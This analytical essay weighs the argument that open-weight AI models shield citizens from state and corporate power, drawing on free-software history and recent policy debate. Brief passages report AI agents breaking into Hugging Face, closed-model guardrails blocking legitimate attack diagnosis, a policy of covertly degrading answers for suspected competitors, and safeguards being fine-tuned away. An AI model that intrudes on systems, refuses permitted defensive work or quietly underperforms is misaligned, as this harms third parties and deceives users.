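# The case that open-weight AI models protect citizens against state and corporate power

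## What open-weight models are and what the argument claims

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private or shares them only with chosen partners, and everyone else uses the model through a service. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on closed models. Some American companies release open-weight models, but according to CNN's August 2026 explainer *Open vs. closed*, the most popular ones come from China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot are the leading developers.

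Defenders of open release give commercial, scientific and political reasons for it. The political argument is that if anyone can hold a copy of a capable model, no company or government can monopolise machine intelligence, and citizens keep a means of checking powerful institutions. Open release is a current policy issue in Washington. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, traces the case for openness to the open-source programmers of the 1980s. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed the letter, including Nvidia and Amazon, and interprets it as an attempt to prevent federal limits on open-weight models. In early August, the White House left open models out of its new voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, according to people who spoke to CNN.

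### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next one. The trained model's abilities depend on the final values of its weights rather than on rules written by a programmer.

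According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the later step in which a computer uses the finished model's weights to answer a question. Both use compute, the hardware and processing that AI runs on, but a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a training run.

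The argument about citizens rests on this difference in cost. A person who downloads a model's weights gets the product of a training run without paying for the run. Inference still costs money, and a good deal of it for big models. Running or adapting the largest open-weight models also takes substantial compute and technical expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

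Training can also continue after release. Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further, for instance on texts in a language that the developer neglected. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in a 2024 report that adapting a model in such ways usually takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a new one. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually a stronger one, so that the student imitates the teacher. Developers of open-weight models can use it to catch up cheaply, and CNN reported that the Trump administration has raised concerns that Chinese laboratories use it on American closed models.

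Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the leading ones are closed. The lag between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it is several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### What a download allows

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines an open model as one whose weights are available. Customers of a closed model send it inputs through a website or a program and receive outputs. They cannot move the model to another computer, and they can alter it only as far as the developer permits.

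Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machine, so their questions and documents don't go to the developer. They can inspect the model by measuring what happens inside the network as it runs, and test it for as long as they like, although they would learn nothing from reading the weights directly, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. They can fine-tune it, including in ways its developer dislikes. They can also copy it and share the copies. The French company Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA says is designed to evade control by any one party.

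*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer cannot rescind access to copies of a model once they are out, and by default cannot see what anyone does with them. It traces both benefits and risks to these two properties. It also notes that people can run an open-weight model on a specialised hosting company's servers, in which case the host knows which model they are using. Only people who run the model on their own machine have the full set of freedoms.

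An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Open-source AI also comes with the code and the information about its training data that people need to use, study, modify and share it. Many developers publish only the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data.

### A newspaper and a ministry

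Suppose a small newspaper receives 40,000 pages of contracts and letters from inside a ministry. The editor suspects that officials steered building work to their friends. Reading everything would take the paper's five reporters most of a year.

The newspaper first rents a closed model. The reporters upload the pages, and the model quickly sorts them, pulls out names and payments, and drafts a chronology. But the pages are now on a company's servers, perhaps within the ministry's own jurisdiction, and some could identify the source. The company also decides what its model will discuss, and its rules may exclude secret documents or allegations against named officials. Such rules do block legitimate users. CNN reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the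 attack because of the guardrails on closed models.

The company can also suspend the newspaper's account or replace the model. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, which makes it hard for scientists to reproduce results. The newspaper's reporters may likewise be unable to reproduce an analysis from March when the ministry's lawyers ask in June how they arrived at it.

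So the paper buys a workstation, downloads an open-weight model, unplugs the network cable and starts again. Nobody outside the office sees the pages. The reporters fine-tune the model on ten years of the ministry's published tenders so that it handles the abbreviations. They keep the exact version they used and give a copy to a partner paper abroad, which can then repeat the analysis. This makes more work for the reporters, because somebody has to set the machine up. The largest models will not fit on it, so they may have to settle for a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

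### Three claims

People who say that open weights protect citizens may be making any of three claims, and often make them all at once.

One claim is that open weights prevent monopoly. Before ChatGPT was released, the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that large companies did most of the work at the frontier, and that such concentrated ownership could centralise "decision rights and power". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) quotes a blunter version from Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion. He objected to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". If the claim is right, the newspaper has an alternative when its supplier raises the price or changes the terms.

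Another claim is that open weights let citizens match institutions. The ministry has analysts, lawyers and a budget, and it can also rent or buy AI. The newspaper can use its own model to get through 40,000 pages about as fast as the ministry could.

The last is that open weights hinder authoritarian capture, in which a government, or a faction inside one, takes control of the AI systems people depend on and uses them to censor, surveil or stay in power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI models increasingly stand between people and information, much as social media platforms do, and that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable. Proponents of the political argument add that whoever controls the developer also controls that decision. A government can more easily pressure three or four companies that serve a whole country than thousands of people who keep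 their own copies of a model.

These claims are separate. Competition among ten closed-model companies would prevent a monopoly, but a government could still order all ten to refuse questions about a ministry. Official and academic documents mostly make only the monopoly claim. Tse and colleagues list "diffusion of power" among the benefits of open weights, by which they mean power passing from a few leading laboratories and countries to other companies, communities and countries. In that passage they do not discuss what a citizen can do against her own government. CSET likewise describes the benefit in terms of balance within the AI industry.

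### The argument in five premises

Defenders seldom set the argument out in steps. Reconstructed from what they have to assume, it runs as follows.

1. **Permanence.** No company or government can take a downloaded model back.
2. **Closeness.** The models citizens can run are near enough in capability to those institutions hold.
3. **Supply.** Someone will keep releasing capable open-weight models.
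4. **Independence.** A downloaded model serves the person who runs it, not the organisation that made it.
5. **Advantage.** Spreading models strengthens citizens more than it strengthens states, dominant companies and attackers.

Therefore open-weight models protect citizens against state and corporate power.

Permanence means that the ministry can't have the newspaper's downloaded copy switched off, so the newspaper can keep using its model throughout the investigation and still has the exact version that the lawyers will ask about. But the copy doesn't improve, while the ministry's systems do. If the last open-weight model is six months behind the frontier when it comes out, the best model the newspaper can get will be two and a half years behind two years later, and will fall another year behind every year after that. Any benefit that has to outlast the current investigation therefore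 needs supply, the continued release of new open-weight models.

How close the paper's model must be to the ministry's depends on the job. To sort contracts by date and payee, the paper needs only a model that is good enough, and the quality of the ministry's model makes no difference. But if the ministry uses a frontier model to search the published extracts for phrases that reveal the source, or to produce forty plausible rebuttals overnight, the two sides are competing and the gap between their models starts to matter. The lag measures only part of that gap, because the ministry may have access to a model that its developer has not released to the public, and the best open-weight model may be too large for the paper's one workstation.

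The reporters can trust the chronology only if the model is independent of its developer. Holding the weights frees them from the developer's account rules, but the developer still chose the training data and shaped the model's behavior. If it trained the model to go easy on certain officials, the model would show the same bias on an offline workstation, and fine-tuning would help only with the biases somebody had noticed. Privacy requires a weaker form of independence, which is that the software running the weights must not send anything out.

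If all four of these hold, the paper has a capable, lasting and trustworthy model. So can everyone else, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who ends up with it. The ministry can run the same file on a thousand machines to go through every journalist's correspondence, and a forger can use it to produce fake letters that fool the paper. Whether open weights protect citizens depends on what citizens gain compared with the people they need protection from, and only the advantage premise addresses this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

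The claims depend on different premises. The monopoly claim depends mostly on closeness and supply, because a company loses its monopoly only if its customers have a rival they would choose, both this year and next. That claim could hold even if the rival model carried some of its maker's biases. The claim about capture depends on permanence, because a government intent on capture will try to eliminate the copies. It also depends on independence, since a government might prefer to capture the developers and let their models spread. The claim about matching institutions requires the strongest forms of closeness and advantage. The newspaper's most modest gain, reading a source's letters without showing them to another company, requires only a model good enough for clerical work and a machine that no data leaves.

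## Roots in free software, the hacker ethic and the cypherpunks

Programmers worked out most of the reasoning behind the five premises between the late 1950s and the early 1990s, while arguing over who could use a computer, change a program or read a message. Defenders of open weights explicitly claim the free-software part of this history as their own. The influence of the hackers and the cypherpunks is harder to document, and some of what looks like influence may be only resemblance.

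### The hackers' machine

In the late 1950s, a group of MIT students got open access to a computer called the TX-0. Levy (1984), in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, describes the code they lived by, which included a rule to mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. MIT's best computers came from IBM and stood in a roped-off area. Students handed in punch cards, which operators ran in batches. But almost anyone could walk into the TX-0 room and start programming. Levy extends the hackers' complaint against IBM to corporate, government and university bureaucracies, which he says hide behind arbitrary rules and use them to consolidate power.

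In one of his stories, a student named Bob Wagner had to do his numerical analysis homework on a clunky electromechanical calculator. He spent two or three months writing three thousand lines of code that made the computer behave like a calculator, then used it to do the homework. The professor gave him a zero. Most people at the time thought computer time too valuable for such projects, but nobody asked Wagner to justify his. The students wanted that freedom, and the newspaper's reporters get the same freedom from their offline workstation.

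Like the hackers, defenders of open weights distrust both companies and governments, and they would rather give people the technology than ask its owners to behave better. The historical link between the two groups is Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's AI Lab whom Steven Levy's *Hackers* portrays as the last true hacker.

The hackers' independence depended on other people's money. The US government had paid for the TX-0 for military purposes, and MIT had enough computers to let students play with an old one. Levy writes that the hackers had power once they sat down at a million-dollar computer, but none of them had bought it. Similarly, people who download weights rely on a training run that someone else paid for.

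### Stallman's freedoms and other people's servers

Stallman resigned from the AI Lab to write GNU, a free replacement for the proprietary operating system Unix. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) promised that users would no longer be "at the mercy of one programmer or company" that owned a program's source code, the text programmers write. Anyone who needed a change could make it or hire someone to make it. He also ruled out proprietary versions, so no distributor could restrict what the next person did with a copy.

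He later put the idea in terms of four freedoms. Stallman, in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, lists them, numbering from zero as programmers do:

- Freedom 0 is to run the program as one wishes.
- Freedom 1 is to study and change the source code.
- Freedom 2 is to redistribute exact copies.
- Freedom 3 is to redistribute modified copies.

The essay is mainly about a way of losing these freedoms that better licences cannot fix. Stallman calls it "service as a software substitute", meaning that a person sends data to someone else's server for a job that a program on her own computer could do. To decide which jobs count, he imagines that she has free copies of all the software involved, all the necessary data and computers as fast as she likes. If she could then finish the job without contacting anyone else's machine, he considers it her own computing, which she ought to control. Translating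 a text passes this test, but buying something from a shop doesn't, because the shop has to take part.

Stallman would object to a newspaper using a rented model to sort 40,000 pages of contracts, because the newspaper could in principle do that work on its own computer. The server's operator receives the pages without needing spyware and can change the software without telling anyone. The state can subpoena the data from the operator. Releasing the server's code as free software does not help, he argues, because free programs "liberate the server operator, but not the server's users".

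Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and by Stallman's reasoning they have given up control of their computing just as ChatGPT's users have, even if they do so because they can't afford the hardware. But he counts a rented server as the renter's own if the renter decides what software runs on it, and he treats the weaker security of the data there as a separate problem. A newspaper that rented a bare server and loaded the weights itself would therefore keep control of its computing, although its source might still worry about the security of the data.

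Stallman is perhaps too severe about hosted open-weight models. He complains that users become dependent on a service because another service usually can't replace it. But when the weights are public, several companies can host the identical model. A customer can then switch hosts if one cuts her off or overcharges her, though she still has to show her documents to whichever one she uses.

The explicit link between free software and open weights comes from industry. Microsoft makes it in its open letter, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made it when he compared his company's Llama models with Linux, the free operating system that now runs most web servers. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) reports his argument that open models would overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken many closed versions of Unix. Unlike this prediction about which product would win,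 Stallman's argument was about who controls a person's computing, so it would hold even if the free program were worse.

### The cypherpunks' tools

The cypherpunks were programmers and cryptographers who wanted to put strong encryption into ordinary people's hands. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, had been circulating *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* since 1988 and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting in September 1992. In it, May (1992) predicted that people would soon communicate and trade without revealing who they were. He wrote that the state would cite national security, drug dealers and tax evaders to justify slowing the technology's spread. He granted that "many of these concerns will be valid" and mentioned trade in national secrets and markets for assassinations. But he thought the technology would spread anyway and change the power of governments and corporations,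 as printing had reduced the power of the medieval guilds.

In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), Eric Hughes argued that governments and corporations benefit from talking about people, so nobody should expect them to grant privacy "out of their beneficence". He concluded that people who want privacy have to write the software for it and publish the code for everyone, instead of lobbying for rights. He added that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border, and that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down".

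That is nearly the permanence premise. Hughes's preference for tools over promises also fits the newspaper's decision. If the pages never leave the office, the reporters don't need an AI company's promise not to read them or a government's promise not to ask for them. But neither manifesto mentions AI, and the similarity doesn't prove that today's defenders of open weights got the idea from May or Hughes. Long legal fights with governments over encryption later tested the cypherpunks' confidence.

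The parallel is weaker in other respects. Cypherpunks wrote their own code, whereas the newspaper has to wait for a company to train a model and give it away, which comes close to relying on the beneficence that Hughes told people not to expect. Encryption software also stays useful longer, because an old program keeps protecting messages until somebody breaks its cipher, while an old model falls further behind with each new one, at least in tasks where the newspaper and the ministry compete.

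May conceded that criminals would use encryption too, including assassins and thieves of state secrets. He argued that nobody could stop it, not that law-abiding people would gain more from it than criminals would. His argument therefore supports permanence but not the advantage premise. Hughes did not think that publishing code was enough, since he wrote that privacy becomes widespread only if people cooperate and make it part of a social contract.

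### Source code and weights

Stallman thought volunteers could replace Unix, though he admitted that part-time work by scattered people would be very hard to coordinate on most projects because the pieces wouldn't fit together. Unix consisted of hundreds of small utilities, each documented separately, and the need for compatibility fixed how most of them had to connect. A volunteer could therefore rewrite one utility at home and test it on an existing Unix system. Only the kernel, the core of the system, needed a small group working closely together. When he asked manufacturers to donate computers, he specified machines suitable for a residential area and "not in need of sophisticated cooling or power".

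Large models can't be divided up this way. Volunteers can collect texts or write training code separately, but training adjusts the weights of the whole network together, so nobody can build the part that handles French grammar at home and contribute it. A leading training run also needs equipment that people don't have at home and that volunteers could hardly afford. Unlike GNU's contributors, who could build the software they wanted to be free, most users of open weights can only adapt what a well-funded developer has built.

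The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects, is more hopeful. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom*, its statement of October 2024, describes current hardware as "powerful enough to rebuild LLMs repetitively" and adds that nearly every proposal in the history of free software looked unrealistic until it happened. This may be right for modest models that help with programming, but it is hard to see how it could be right for frontier models at present costs.

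Repair is the other difficulty. A programmer who finds a fault in free software can read the source code, locate the lines responsible, rewrite them and predict fairly well what the change will do. The numbers in a model have no such labels. Nobel and colleagues describe two habits of open-source programmers that depend on readable code:

- **Pull requests.** A programmer proposes a change for the original project to adopt. The chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly send Linux improvements that support their own hardware, and every other user of Linux gets them too. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't do this for a model, since they can't tell how a change to the weights would affect its behaviour without understanding and experimenting with the training data.
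- **Forks.** A group copies a project and takes it in a new direction. Apple built the core of macOS from free code in this way, which it could do because it had the source code and not just the finished programs.

They consider fine-tuning less than a fork because it adjusts a model within the limits of its original data and design. They doubt that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. They compare the weights to a baked cake, from which nobody can recover the exact ingredients and method. If a model overuses the word "delve", outsiders can guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they can't check. Anyone who fixes such a habit by fine-tuning must repeat the work when the developer releases a new version.

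Nobel and colleagues somewhat understate what weights allow. People have fine-tuned away all of Llama's safeguards, which is a large change. A team without the original training data can also use distillation, which means training a network of a different design on the old model's outputs. But this takes a lot of compute, and the new model is likely to pick up the old one's biases, so distillation would do little to reassure someone worried about what the developer hid in the model.

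### Whether weights alone confer freedom

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded in 1985, does not consider weights alone enough to make a model free. Weights let people run and share a model if the licence permits, but Stallman held that the freedom to study and change a program requires its source code.

Kooyman and Siewicz, the foundation's executive director and licensing manager, set out its thinking in slides for a 2025 conference, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*. They accept that the non-software parts of an AI system have no equivalent of source code. They conclude that users need all the things necessary to control their computing, including free training data. These must allow "retraining from scratch" as well as further training of the finished model. According to the news site FOSS Force, the foundation will not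 call a machine learning application free unless all its training data and the scripts that process it respect the four freedoms. This is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's rival standard, the Open Source AI Definition.

The FSF presents its criteria as unfinished. Kooyman and Siewicz leave open whether anyone may ethically use a model whose training data is unavailable. Other free-software programmers disagree about what weights are. A contributor to a discussion at Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, wrote in *Explain why freedom matters here* that models "aren't source code" and are hard or impossible to analyse directly. Debian's developers later withdrew a formal resolution on AI, and readers of the Linux news site LWN then argued over whether weights were software. One of them, pabs (2025), pointed out in *Back to basics* that developers often have no legal right to redistribute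 their training data, which is a practical obstacle to the FSF's demand.

The FSF's standard is also demanding for a citizen with a practical problem. The newspaper could not afford to retrain a large model even with all the training data, though a university or a rival company could use the data to look for signs of tampering on the paper's behalf. But the newspaper's gains in privacy and permanence come from holding the weights and running them offline, whether or not the FSF would call the model free. Some free-software activists take a similarly practical view of AI tools. In *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, a post for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Gingerich (2026) sees a huge number of problems with language models but reports that people are using them to regain control of devices whose makers had locked them out.

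The FSF's opposition to restrictions on use helps the ministry as much as the newspaper. Some developers release models under "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid listed harmful uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. In April 2026 the foundation called these licences nonfree and unethical, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* reported. Freedom 0 applies to everyone who runs the program, so a free licence could not forbid the ministry to use the model to search journalists' letters.

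Stallman's freedoms protect the person who runs the software, but when citizens deal with the state, it is often the state that runs it. The activist Self (2025) points out in *Your digital life isn't yours* that machine learning already filters job applications and may decide who gets a loan. If a government office uses an open-weight model to help it turn down an applicant, she doesn't control how the model is used. She could download the same model and test it for bias, which is more than she could do with a closed one, but the office still chooses the instructions, the records and the cut-off score.

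## The liberty case: owning a model rather than renting one

Stallman objected to online services because they take away people's control over their own computing. Since 2023, several technologists have raised a similar objection to rented AI. They worry more than he did about political power, because they think whoever controls the strongest models may be able to control other people.

### Howard's argument against licensing

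Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the most detailed version of the case in July 2023. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was replying to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for powerful models and possibly a licence for anyone who wanted to develop one. His argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. A regulator who wants a guarantee must keep the model itself away from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service.
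2. People who hold the full model can do far more than customers of the service. They can fine-tune it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next model, so their lead grows.
3. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, everyone who wants money or power will try to get a full model. Rich organisations can train one, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Others can use theft, bribery or blackmail, because a model is a file that anyone can copy.
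4. Society then splits into "haves", among them big companies, governments and organised crime, and "have-nots", who get only the supervised service.
5. The people who most want power end up controlling such a large advantage. Historically, Howard says, large differences in power have led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

Howard makes this argument only for a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary and might let big companies bend the rules in their favour, but says "we can live with it". By his reasoning, the more dangerous safety advocates believe AI to be, the more they should worry about only a few organisations having it.

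The first step is too strict. Regulators seldom demand a guarantee of safety, and they could allow the release of weaker models while restricting the most dangerous ones. In a passage Howard quotes, the white paper itself suggests holding back only potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe.

The third and fourth steps are also in some tension. If models leak as easily as Howard says, many people will end up with them, and power will be less concentrated than he fears. He would presumably reply that the leaks go to the wrong people, since a newspaper that obeys the law could use only the supervised service while a criminal gang ran the stolen file. This is a good objection to a licensing law that nobody can enforce, but it is weaker if the law works.

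Howard gives very little support for his claim that history shows violence to be the only way of undoing such differences in power. He quotes John F. Kennedy on violent revolution, but he also quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit, who says the 1985 Mexico City earthquake turned the public against the one-party system. The ruling party eventually lost the presidency in an election. Britain extended the vote over a century without a revolution. A more modest claim, that people with unchecked power often abuse it, would be enough for Howard's argument.

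He also thinks controls on training would need intolerable surveillance. People could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, so a government would have to watch personal computers as well as data centres. He shares the Software Freedom Conservancy's optimism about volunteers, but pooled training looks less likely now that frontier training runs cost far more than $100 million.

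Instead of licensing, Howard wants governments to regulate how people use models, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine, and to hold people liable for harm they cause. He wants everyone else to have the models, since most people are "not Bad Guys" and experts with full access could work on defences. But a well-meaning majority doesn't show that open access is safe if one attacker can do a great deal of damage. Rules on use would also do little to protect the newspaper if the ministry is the user, because the state would have to enforce them against itself.

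Howard wrote that "we have time" to work out better rules, and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Other supporters of decentralisation have since planned for transformative AI to arrive much sooner.

### The joint statement and LeCun

In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually collected 1,821 signatures. The statement accepts that people can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It adds that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power.

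The signatories included the journalist Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the French and Taiwanese digital ministers, and employees of Meta, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Such a mixed group was unlikely to agree on a manifesto against state and corporate power. They asked for "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, and said they disagreed about how developers should release models. One of their aims was to help regulators monitor large AI systems. A government could follow much of this advice by letting outside researchers inspect models, without giving citizens copies.

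Mozilla took a firmer position on release the following spring. In a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, Mozilla (2024) urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed the joint statement while at Meta, but he is known for a different argument. He expects people to learn most of what they know about the world through AI assistants, and he concludes that a democracy needs many assistants from many makers, much as it needs more than one newspaper. Howard similarly writes that someone who secretly controls a model that mediates all information can censor whatever they please and shape what people believe.

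This argument depends on variety, which copying alone does not provide. If ten million people download the same popular model, they all get the same slant, and at first its maker has as much influence over them as the owner of a closed model would. They do gain the ability to change it. LeCun's case therefore requires a supply of models from different developers, or enough people with the skill and money to fine-tune the ones they have.

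### Buterin on the distant emperor

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more afraid of governments. In November 2023 he published an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

In that essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not watch everyone, and had to rely on local agents who did not always carry out his wishes, so some places stayed fairly free. Modern transport reduced the protection that distance gave. AI may also remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch, since software can read what surveillance collects. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that an elite of 500, or even a board of five, could use similar tools to keep control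 of a country. Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to carry out terrible orders, but a dictator with an army of robots would not face such refusals.

This explains the danger better than Howard's historical claim does, because it identifies what has limited governments and how AI could remove that limit. But a model on a citizen's laptop would not necessarily restore the limit. A ministry that uses AI to read everyone's messages can keep doing so no matter how many citizens have their own models.

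Buterin proposes building defences, of which open models are only one part. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they don't hand more power to a central authority. His examples include encryption, open-source vaccines and better indoor air. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a person with an immune condition during an outbreak in 2042. Her open-source assistant, which runs on her own device, steers her towards restaurants with clean air. Thousands of people supply the air readings through cryptographic methods that reduce the risk of leaks. The local model keeps her medical condition private, but air filters and testers do the most to stop the disease.

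Buterin criticises people who want to decentralise AI but neglect defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he argues, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. On this view, giving everyone a technology that favours attackers could cause the concentration of power that open release is supposed to prevent. He therefore accepts the advantage premise only if people also build the defences.

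Buterin also doubts that competition between many AIs would keep power balanced. Ethereum's community has tried hard to prevent any one program from running most of its network, and the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%. He credits this to coordinated effort and says the market would not have done it automatically. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead too quickly for such an effort to work.

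For the 2023 essay, Buterin also polled his online followers on whether they would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI for a decade or everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. Such polls are weak evidence about the public, but they suggest that people who dislike monopoly do not necessarily want immediate access for all. Buterin wondered whether banning extremely advanced research and requiring every permitted model to be open source might be more popular than licensing.

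By 2025 he was considering how to respond if powerful AI was perhaps five years away. He thought militaries were the most likely cause of a disaster, and noted that safety laws normally exempt them. He proposed legal liability for harm, with most of it falling on users. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need signed approval from all three of a set of international bodies each week to keep working, and nobody could approve one machine without approving all the others.

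Howard would probably see those three bodies as another licensing board. Buterin's scheme leaves consumer hardware alone, so the newspaper's workstation would keep running while the ministry's data centre stopped. But Buterin expects the workstation to be far behind the frontier. He thinks the most powerful models will probably be closed, and that laptops will trail supercomputers by about five years.

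### Krikorian on landlords

In *Owners, not renters* (January 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares the provider of a closed model to a landlord who can change the terms at any time. He argues that AI agents will soon negotiate for people and filter what they see, so people should ask whose interests an agent serves. If a company owns the agent, he argues, the company's interests come first.

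One example he gave in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, a June interview with Hendrix (2026), was research from Princeton and the University of Washington. He said it found AI agents more likely to recommend sponsored products than what the user might want. He said he wants "seven billion" artificial general intelligences, each working for one person, rather than seven. He wants to follow the example of the messaging service Signal, which cannot hand over people's messages to the police because it cannot read them.

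A government may also order a company to cut off access to the models it rents out. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Sovereign AI*, a blog post from Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, warns that anyone whose whole system depends on a single laboratory's model is "one policy decision away from a serious problem". John Dickerson, Mozilla.ai's chief executive, thinks this worry is only a small part of the problem.

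Krikorian says people rent because closed models come with hosting, safeguards and billing in one package, while users of open models have to assemble the parts from dozens of projects. He has chosen closed models for his own late-night projects. His personal agent, built on open-source software, costs him about $1,500 a month to run. He thinks moving the work to his laptop might cut this to $50, which he still considers too expensive for most people. He also calls compute "the choke point". The newspaper could perhaps afford to own its model, but many of the seven billion could not.

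Krikorian bases his hopes on Mozilla's history. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95% of the browser market, and Firefox helped bring that down to 55% within a few years. He takes this as a sign that open technology wins when it becomes the better deal. But he mentions that social networks and mobile platforms became walled gardens in the meantime. Users who controlled their browser still spent much of their time on services they didn't control. The same could happen with an open model if the useful data and tools stay with a few companies.

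He makes modest claims about capability. Small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) now do specific tasks well on hardware that organisations already own. He wants open models that work offline for everyday use, but is content for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep what he calls the "extreme frontier". His position supports using open models for the newspaper's clerical work and to protect its privacy, but it concedes much of the argument that the newspaper can match the ministry.

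Krikorian also accepts a gatekeeper for some dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Mythos, which found a large number of security flaws in Firefox. Krikorian did not call for Anthropic to publish the model's weights. He wanted volunteers who maintain important software to be able to use such tools too, and said the industry should widen access "to the right people under the right measures", which would still require somebody to decide who the right people are.

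Krikorian wants public policy to fund or encourage alternatives to the big providers. People who mainly fear companies can ask the state for this help, but those who fear the state need another source of money. Part of Buterin's 2025 essay therefore covers ways for large groups to fund shared projects without a central committee. An open model paid for by a government grant would let the newspaper stop depending on an AI company. If the ministry then ended the grant, the paper could keep using its copy but might never get a better one.

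### A research commons instead of open release

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shares the fear of concentrated power but rejects "openness at all costs". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks seriously. He objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier and what they may work on.

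Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. He objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". The episode also supports Krikorian's point about landlords, since a customer may not be able to tell when a rented model starts giving her worse answers.

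Konwinski wants a research commons, a shared institution with its own frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He compares this to the early internet, which stayed open because particular people chose to keep its foundations open to anyone. The comparison is weaker on cost, because publishing a protocol is cheap and he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He admits that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets and hopes that having less money will lead its researchers to new methods.

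In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez think the debate has offered people a bad choice between letting a few laboratories hold all the power and letting powerful open models spread without safety oversight. They consider both fears legitimate and argue that open weights alone cannot answer them. Weak open models avoid the safety problem but leave power with the laboratories. If open models match the best closed ones, nobody can enforce safeguards on them after release, and a government that already restricts closed models of that strength is unlikely to allow their release.

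This is a serious problem for the claim that open weights let citizens match institutions. It matters less for the newspaper's clerical work, for which a weak and harmless model is enough.

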